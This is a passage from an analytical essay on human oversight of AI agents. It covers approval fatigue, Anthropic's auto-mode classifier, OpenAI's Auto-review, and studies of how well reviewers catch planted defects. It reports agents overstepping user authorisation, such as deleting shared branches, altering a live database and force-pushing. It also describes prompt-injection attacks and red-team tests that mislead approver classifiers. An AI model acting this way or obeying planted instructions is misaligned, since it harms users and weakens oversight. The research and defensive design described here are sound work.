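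Their four conditions support Green's case about as much as they answer it. A strict reading would disqualify many approval jobs that exist today. But the conditions set no numbers for "sufficient" power or "suitable" knowledge, so a loose reading would pass almost anyone. A manager who catches 80% of bad payments and one who catches 13.6% can both appear to meet the conditions until someone measures how many they catch. Good design can't ensure the fourth condition, good intentions, either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work might make good intentions more likely.

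### Setting the terms before the agent starts

Two of the researchers behind the four conditions, Baum and Langer, also worked on the account of anticipatory oversight that contains the secretary agent. Baum and colleagues reason as follows:

1. If a person reviews every action, the agent loses the independence that made it worth using.
2. If a person reviews only the overall pattern, some harms will already have happened.
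3. Some harms, like the neglect of the students, exist only in the pattern.
4. So people must exercise part of their control before the agent acts, by laying down the terms on which it works.

They call these terms a "normative agenda". It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values apply when no rule covers a case, and when it must return a decision to a person. The group leader's agenda might tell the agent to keep unpublished manuscripts private, to treat supervision as a priority, and to ask her before turning the same student away a second time. At the end of the week she reads through what the agent did and revises the agenda to cover what she forgot to mention. She has to write this down because the agent hasn't had the training and conversations from which a human secretary would have learned much of it.

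This also requires software that can represent reasons and their exceptions as well as flat rules, keep records that she can compare with the agenda, and apply her revisions promptly.

On this account, if the agent leaks a manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen, she may deserve no blame. She still owes the manuscript's author an explanation, because she had the chance to take precautions against leaks in general, even though she could not have stopped this one. Shoemaker, a philosopher of responsibility, would disagree because he thinks people answer only for harms that reflect their judgement, and hers was faultless.

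Baum and colleagues admit that an agenda and a file of inspection notes can create an illusion of control. A company could produce both without changing anything. A more basic difficulty is that an agenda covers only what somebody thought of, and a trigger that depends on the agent's own doubts won't go off when the agent has been fooled. Triggers built into the harness don't depend on the agent's doubts, but they work by requesting a person's approval. The account therefore keeps action approval for selected cases, and its first premise counts only against reviewing every action.

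Baum and colleagues think the record of existing agents suggests that the software doesn't yet meet the requirements placed on it. They conclude that high-risk uses should wait until it does.

### Should rules require approvals?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that experienced users of the company's coding agent approve fewer individual actions than new users and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic infers from this that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends that regulators focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, and leave the method open.

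Anthropic sells agents, and a rule requiring them to stop for approval at every step would make them less useful to its customers. In the same publication it describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive promote a similar story. None of this makes the argument wrong, and approval fatigue is a good reason to expect little from blanket approval. But the most striking figure on approval fatigue, the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers caught, also comes from Anthropic.

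What users do is weaker evidence of what is safe. An interruption shows that someone was watching, but not how many harmful actions they missed. Anthropic itself notes that an agent's software work is unusually easy to supervise, and that checking its work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

The argument also applies mainly to rules that require approval for every action, and hardly at all to a rule that would require it for a few irreversible ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from customers appeared irreversible, so such a rule might add little friction. The company seems to accept the practice of seeking approval for some actions, though not a rule that requires it. Its *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* says people should keep control before high-stakes decisions. In one of its examples, an agent finds that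 a company is overspending on software subscriptions, and the company would probably want a person to approve before the agent cancels any.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Every position so far relies on capable people, if only to write the limits and read the records. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt that they will stay capable. Automation takes over the ordinary work that keeps up people's skills and their sense of what is going on, and it leaves them with the rare emergencies, for which they are then least prepared. For example, a clerk who no longer matches invoices gradually forgets what each supplier usually charges, which is the knowledge needed to spot a false invoice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

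Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi say that "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves plans that are confident and easy to skim. If developers train on those approvals as signs of success, later agents will produce more such plans, and reviewers will find it even easier to approve them without thinking.

Nobody has yet demonstrated this loop, and the evidence for the decline in skills is uneven. Much of it concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Some of the evidence is anecdotal, such as a blog post and a Reddit thread. It is plausible that overseeing agents erodes the overseer's skills, but the size of the effect is unknown.

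They propose six groups of remedies, applied here to the invoices:

| Remedy | Example | For the finance manager |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view first | Judges an invoice before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Fewer, better decisions | Related actions arrive together | Sees all of the day's changed bank details at once |
| Monitoring of the reviewer | Someone plants known errors | Receives an occasional false invoice as a test |
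| Training | Regular practice without AI | Matches a batch of invoices by hand every month |
| Scheduling | Breaks and rotation | Shares the reviewing with a colleague |
| Role design | Reviewers gain nothing from approving | Has no target for the number of invoices cleared |

The planted errors may be the most useful of these, because they directly measure how often reviewers miss errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against the reviewers.

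One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that judging a document is much easier than following a many-step plan as it runs, and that agents are changing faster than research on their users. These points show that adapting will be hard, but not that it won't happen. Another reply, which they don't fully address, is that friction, rotation and practice by hand take time, and a company might find it cheaper to remove the agent's ability to edit bank details.

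### Where the positions divide

None of these writers thinks that a person's presence amounts to control, and none of the main positions would require a person to approve every action. The writers would probably all accept that an agent should stop before paying a newly changed account, but they disagree about whether the law should require that stop or leave the method to the company.

The difference is clearer in the example of the secretary agent. Someone who only approves or interrupts single actions won't notice that the agent is neglecting students, because no single action is bad. Only someone who said beforehand that students matter, and who later reads a week of the agent's refusals together, is likely to notice.

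They also disagree about agents that work too fast for anyone to follow, such as one defending a computer network during an attack. Mitchell and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, would insist on some human control however useful the agent was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept the agent if it demonstrably tracked its designers' reasons and a person was accountable for the outcome. If the stakes were high, Baum and colleagues would delay its use until its limits and records met their standard. By Anthropic's criterion, nobody is in a position to intervene effectively, but the company doesn't say whether such an agent should therefore be prohibited.

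All of these answers could change with better evidence about the agent. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a view in the weapons debate that does not depend on such evidence. The Holy See, among others, considers it wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine becomes.

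## How agent products divide actions between software and people

Each agent product comes with default settings that determine which actions run immediately, which go to an automated check and which wait for the user's approval. Many users probably never change these settings, so a developer's documentation is good evidence of which actions need approval in practice. It is weaker evidence that the controls work, because the developer usually ran or paid for the tests it reports. Most of the published detail concerns coding agents, and it can go out of date within weeks.

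### The mechanisms on offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people set boundaries on what the agent could reach, 15 prompted for approval during a run, and 14 let people write rules. Most products therefore combined at least two of these controls.

A rule can allow a type of tool call, forbid it, or leave the decision to the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these rules, whereas written instructions affect only what the model tries to do. Five of the 14 rule systems in the survey relied on the model to follow written instructions, and the rules available to ordinary users were mostly of this weaker kind.

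A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach once they run. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and lets it write only to the current project folder and some temporary ones. Sandboxes also reduce interruptions. According to Wang, Li and Tian, Anthropic reported 84% fewer approval prompts when sandboxed actions could run without approval. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and many tasks need network access.

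Claude Code has a mode that normally blocks edits until the user accepts a written plan. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* explains that the user can first rewrite the plan in a text editor. The user accepts the plan by choosing either automated review or manual approval of each edit, so the same click also sets how closely they will supervise the work.

Some products let users only approve or reject an action, while others add an "always allow" option. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets users edit an action before approving it. The survey found that Manus, a general-purpose agent, showed users little more than a request for permission. Claude Code showed the raw command, which programmers can often judge but most other people can't. Users got the most information when they reviewed plans or changes to files, but most requests were to approve single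 commands.

In a takeover, the user does part of the work by hand. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, shows the agent's web browser as the agent works, and the user can take control of the browser and later hand it back. The user and the agent also edit the plan together. Magentic-UI pauses for the user's approval before actions that may be hard to undo. Its developers mark each type of action as always, never or sometimes needing approval, and a language model decides whether each "sometimes" action needs it.

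Browser agents make those judgements difficult. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click by itself reveals little about what it will do, but may confirm a destructive operation. A typed command is often easier to audit, though it usually has more direct power over files and networks.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Automated approvers review many of the actions that users would otherwise have to approve themselves. Anthropic released one for Claude Code, called auto mode, as a preview on 24 March 2026. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company built it because users approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggested fatigue, and because some had turned to a setting that skips the prompts.

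Anthropic's staff had also logged cases of agents going beyond what their users wanted. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. Another tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent is trying to help but does more than the user would approve. The designers also considered honest mistakes and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, much as the thief did with the note about new bank details.

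Each action goes through up to three steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that the agent could run almost any code under it.
2. File reads and edits inside the project run without review, with a few exceptions such as edits to Claude Code's own settings.
3. A classifier, which is a separate language model, reviews nearly everything else, including most commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

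Anthropic allows edits inside the project because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. This makes sense for code, but much less for a file of supplier bank details.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower second stage.

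Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and left out the results because they might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received everything. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested. By September 2026, the classifier also received the project's file of standing instructions.

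If the invoice agent worked under auto mode, the classifier would receive the manager's request and the attempted payment but not the thief's email. The email could not influence the classifier directly, but the classifier could not determine whether the new account number came from a trusted record, came from an email or was made up by the agent. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted instructions. A separate check scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

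The classifier also interprets permission narrowly. Whatever the agent chooses to do on its own initiative counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. The default rules block four groups of actions:

- Destroying data for good or sending it to outsiders.
- Weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
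- Relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source, or searching for passwords it could use.
- Skipping review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to customers or changing shared systems.

Anthropic has since added many specific rules to the classifier. It now blocks an agent from merging code that no person has approved, and from writing to the files that hold its session history, which a person would need to find out what happened. The rules also include exceptions for routine work, such as installing software components that the project already lists.

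When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests, so an agent doing only ordinary work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average. Harmful actions that the classifier lets through don't count towards either limit, so they never trigger a pause.

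An unattended run has no user to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached either limit. By September, it instead kept the action blocked and let the agent continue.

### What the March 2026 tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
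|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks. It also let through harmful actions that the first stage had flagged, and these made up more than half of the overeager actions the whole system missed. A company that cared more about preventing harm than avoiding delay could send everything the first stage flags to a person, but that would produce about 850 needless requests per 10,000 ordinary actions.

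In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. When one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier accepted this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

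The 17% figure rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came only from Anthropic staff, in sessions where someone had refused the action or flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. They are still more informative about the ordinary accidents auto mode is meant to prevent than the artificial leaks are.

Later tests by or for Anthropic gave better results, though on different cases. In an August 2026 trial, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the company had also shown to human testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks include some Anthropic had seen, but the improved classifier also caught about half of the previously missed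 attacks in a set Apollo had kept secret.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, which cover individuals and smaller organisations. Enterprise customers and those who used Claude Code through cloud providers still had to choose it.

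The default soon spread further. By 28 September, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the general default. Anthropic now documents it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, without limiting this to certain plans. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. It promised to email the administrators of Enterprise accounts before changing their defaults. Users can still choose manual mode, and organisations can turn auto mode off.

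The default rules for blocking actions have also changed. In March, they blocked an agent from sending changes straight to the main branch, the shared version of a project's code. By September, they allowed this if the changes broke no other rule. A team that wants a person to decide must now add its own rule.

Users cannot override some refusals in Anthropic's auto mode. The classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

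Auto mode, which is meant to save the user's attention, also reduces another kind of interruption. It encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask what the user meant, though the agent can still ask. An agent that asked what "clean up" covered could avoid the misreadings of consent found in March.

Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. When auto mode is the default, users have to notice that their work has become high-stakes and change the setting.

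### How Codex differs

Codex relies more on isolation. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which the agent can read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere, use the network, or take any action in a connected app that the app labels as destructive.

As of June 2026, those requests went to the user by default, but users could send most of them to Auto-review, an automated approver that OpenAI had released in April. Auto-review changes only who answers the agent's requests to leave the sandbox, and the sandbox stays the same size.

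Like auto mode, Auto-review receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but never the model's hidden reasoning. Unlike auto mode, it also receives the agent's visible updates and the results of relevant tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A reviewer with this information could notice that a new account number came from an unverified email, but the email could also mislead it.

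Auto-review rates the risk of each request. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests, can approve high-risk ones only with enough evidence of the user's permission, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails for a technical reason, the action doesn't run. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

| Product and setting | Runs without asking the user | Goes to the user | What the user is shown |
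|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | File reads in the project | Most edits, commands and network requests | The command, or the old and new text |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reads and project edits, plus whatever the classifier approves | Actions the user's rules reserve, and actions after repeated blocks | A notice of most blocks and a list of recent ones |
| Codex, default setting | Reads, edits and commands inside the sandbox | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some actions in connected apps | A request for approval |
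| Codex with Auto-review | The same, plus whatever the reviewer approves | Permission to operate other apps on screen, and cases where the agent stops to ask | The review's status, sometimes with a risk level and a judgement on the user's permission |
| Magentic-UI | Actions that its developers or a model judge harmless | The plan, and actions that may be hard to undo | An editable plan and the live browser |

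Software can sometimes overrule a person's approval. A Codex user can approve one retry of an action that Auto-review refused, but Auto-review checks the action again and may refuse it again if its policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal. The user would then have to change the settings or do the job by hand.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

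OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that its employees had approved, and counts this as evidence that Auto-review is easy to work with. It probably is, but the figure may be weak evidence that Auto-review's approvals were right. Anthropic regards its own users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many approve by reflex, and OpenAI's employees may have done the same.

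Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three categories, but 90.2% when the test included other kinds of harm, such as deleting data. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter. Anthropic reported a higher miss rate, 17%, in March, but the results are hard to compare because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's came from real work.

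Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison, in which the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no approver, so nearly all of the difference came from the models. Auto-review reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is better evidence that an automated approver can help.

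Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantee and that testers found ways to mislead it. Auto-review also never checks what an agent does inside the sandbox. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI combines Auto-review with other limits in its own work. Codex must stay in a sandbox and needs approval to contact an unfamiliar website.

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired the "untrusted" setting on 20 August, six days after auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans. The setting was for users who wanted to be asked more often, and it required approval for every command that could change something, even inside the sandbox.

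### Interruptions against protection

Wang, Li and Tian argue that no existing type of control offers strong protection without demanding much of users' attention. They rate action approval as strong but tiring, and fixed boundaries as moderate in both protection and the attention they require. Written rules can be strong too, but the strongest require skills that most users lack. These ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements, and the one for action approval seems generous. Approval protects users only if they read the requests, and the survey also describes users turning into "OK-button machines".

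Attempts to make approval less tiring can weaken it. Each click on "always allow" prevents a future interruption but permanently widens what the agent may do. Only two of the 21 products let users narrow those permissions again, and none gave users an overview of how far the agent's permissions had widened during a session. Auto mode partly addresses this by suspending the broadest permissions, but they return when the user leaves the mode.

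The survey's finding that no product checked an agent's actions against the user's request is out of date, and was arguably wrong when the survey appeared in May. Auto mode has made this check since March 2026. Auto-review, released in late April, makes the same check and also adjusts its approval requests to the estimated risk, which no product in the survey did.

This undermines one of the survey's arguments for human involvement, that the developers of all 21 products had independently chosen to rely on people. Anthropic has since made automated approval the default in Claude Code, and OpenAI offers it as an option in Codex. In any case, the original choice showed what developers thought they could sell or defend, not necessarily what worked.

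It also argues, more convincingly, that some requests are ambiguous because the user left out information, which a more capable model can't recover. The misses in Anthropic's March tests fit this description. A better classifier might notice more often that "clean up the PR" leaves open whether force-pushing is included, but only the user can answer that.

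## Experiments on approval: what people catch and when agents ask

Products that approve most actions automatically still rely on people to catch what the software misses and to answer agents' questions. Records of everyday use seldom show how well people do this, because nobody knows how many bad actions got through. Researchers can instead plant a bad action and count how many people notice it.

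### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

The 13.6% figure for human reviewers comes from a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew the trial only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no damage.

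Auto mode judged the same commands. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and auto mode to approve every command would have blocked 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone and 13.6% for a person alone.

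The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to notice too. People caught six of the 116, or about 5%, and even allowing for chance, the true rate was probably no higher than 11%. If their chance of noticing a command had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. This is some evidence against the usual argument for keeping both, which is that a person notices different things from the software.

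This affects the decision to ask. Suppose the invoice company had an approver this good and a manager who caught the same 5% of what the approver missed. If 1% of payments are bad and each review costs $2, having the manager also check every payment would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded about $35,000. Without the approver, the threshold was about $1,470.

People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) mentions a study that observed four software engineers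 and found that their engagement fell as a task went on. That supports fatigue, although four people is a very small sample.

Showing each tester a single command also hides how much people differ. The result could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one tester in seven is careful and catches nearly all of them. A company should send people fewer requests in the first case and choose its reviewers better in the second.

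The testers had little reason to care, since neither the code nor the data was theirs. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and announced the results in the same post as its decision to make auto mode the default. The post doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused in the trial, and an approver that refused everything would have blocked all 1,053 dangerous ones. Auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in the March tests, so refusing indiscriminately is unlikely to explain its lead over the testers. The gap is so large that auto mode is very probably safer than a person who clicks through prompts, but how it compares with an attentive developer is much less certain.

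### Checking and still missing the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. This gave them much more to work with than a permission prompt, which may show only one command and which a person can answer in a second.

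The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, an obvious defect made the automatic checks fail, and a comment with the code revealed the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect, where the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result (39%). To find out why, Dissanayake and colleagues separated three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

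The participants did well on the behavioural measure, doing some checking beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the results at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent wrote code to compute a running total of a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

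In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only general checks. In 40, they tested something that the requirements gave them reason to worry about, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in two more cases by other means. Most of the failures therefore happened before the participant had seen evidence of a problem, but in five cases the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

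Participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign that they had missed a defect. Time was more informative, because participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Participants also had some sense of their own effort. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher out of five on the task where they succeeded.

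Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the advanced group had only seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegate to agents aren't necessarily better at reviewing the results.

A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after an obvious one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

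The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three solutions. This modestly supports the proposal to send reviewers planted errors, provided they are told afterwards what they missed. But practice could explain part of the rise, and one participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions", a reaction to being in an experiment.

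How often people catch defects depends heavily on which ones the researchers plant. In this study, the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Comparing the 39% with Anthropic's 13.6% therefore doesn't show that reviewing finished code works three times as well as approving commands.

### Editing the plan or approving the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both plan approval and action approval. It assigned 248 people to four groups that used an agent for everyday tasks in a simulation. One group let the agent plan and carry out the tasks alone, another approved or corrected each action, a third edited the plan beforehand, and the last did both. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

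| Task | Agent's original plan | Agent alone | Person checks actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change an alarm | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
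| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages could be due to chance, but two of the tasks are revealing. In the currency task, the agent's plan put both exchanges into one step. The system could carry out only one action per step, so the second exchange never happened. People who checked each action could not add the missing exchange, and none of them got the right result.

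For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was good, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who only edited the plan couldn't fix this, while those who checked the actions roughly quadrupled the success rate.

Involving people can also do harm. The agent's plan for the alarm was correct, but letting people edit it cut the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent carried it out alone. A company that counts only the errors people fix, and not those they introduce, will overestimate the value of plan approval. Taking part also increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence.

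He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In all four groups, people judged correctly about half the time. Half of the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all of them would have done about as well. Depending on the task and group, people judged correctly in only 3% to 27% of cases on the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, and in 75% to 97% on the other three.

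Editing a plan did not make people better at judging it, though 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans changed at least one. People can change a plan a good deal without noticing what is wrong with it, so the high rate at which Claude Code users reject plans is weak evidence that they read plans closely.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. The fault in the currency plan arose from the system's rule of one action per step, and participants couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't show whether people misjudge bad plans in general or only those for riskier tasks.

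In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on whether participants encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping those that remained. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

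These results are compatible with the damage that plan editing did to the alarm task, because He and colleagues measured whether the task came out right, while Chen and colleagues measured whether the agent did something problematic along the way. An over-edited plan could leave an alarm unset without the agent doing anything problematic. A company may be willing to accept some unfinished work from an agent that handles money in exchange for fewer dangerous actions.

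Chen and colleagues also found that people who were able to step in still had to recognise when their judgement was needed. A finance manager watching the invoice agent might see it type a new account number and not intervene, because this looks like any other data entry. A plan that rules out changes to supplier records would prevent the change even if the manager didn't notice it, provided that the harness enforces the plan.

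### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent can mark such a moment itself by asking a question. To test whether agents do this, researchers usually remove some information from a task's complete instructions and see whether the agent asks for it.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real problems from public software projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. The language model GPT-4o rewrote each problem as a short summary that left out details such as code excerpts and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user. It answered the agent's questions from the original description, or replied that it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there.

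Each agent received either the full or the shortened version and one of three prompts about asking questions. The neutral prompt told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success. In the table, a missed question means that an agent with the shortened version didn't ask, and a needless one means that an agent with the full version did.

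| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strongest prompt | Needless, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strongest prompt, Llama had the lowest rate of missed questions only because it asked almost every time. Qwen never asked. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that kept both missed and unnecessary questions fairly low. Encouraging DeepSeek to ask made it ask less often, so a company that adds "ask if unsure" to its agent's instructions has to test the wording on the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

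In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. This raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% compared with working from the summary without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full instructions, and Llama reached 54%. An agent that decides for itself whether to ask will miss some of these gains.

Agents that asked more questions did not always learn more. Qwen asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Some of DeepSeek's questions were probably too technical for a user to answer. None of the success rates account for the user's time, which a company would have to subtract from the benefit of asking.

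The simulated user was always available and probably more cooperative than a real one. The summaries were less detailed than the vague reports people write, which tend to keep some code or an error message. This should have made the gaps easier to notice, but most models still missed them.

All six models are now old, but better models haven't removed the problem. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened versions of the same benchmark. They assigned detecting missing information and writing the code to different agents. This setup solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Both setups used the same model, so how developers organise an agent can affect whether it asks at the right moment.

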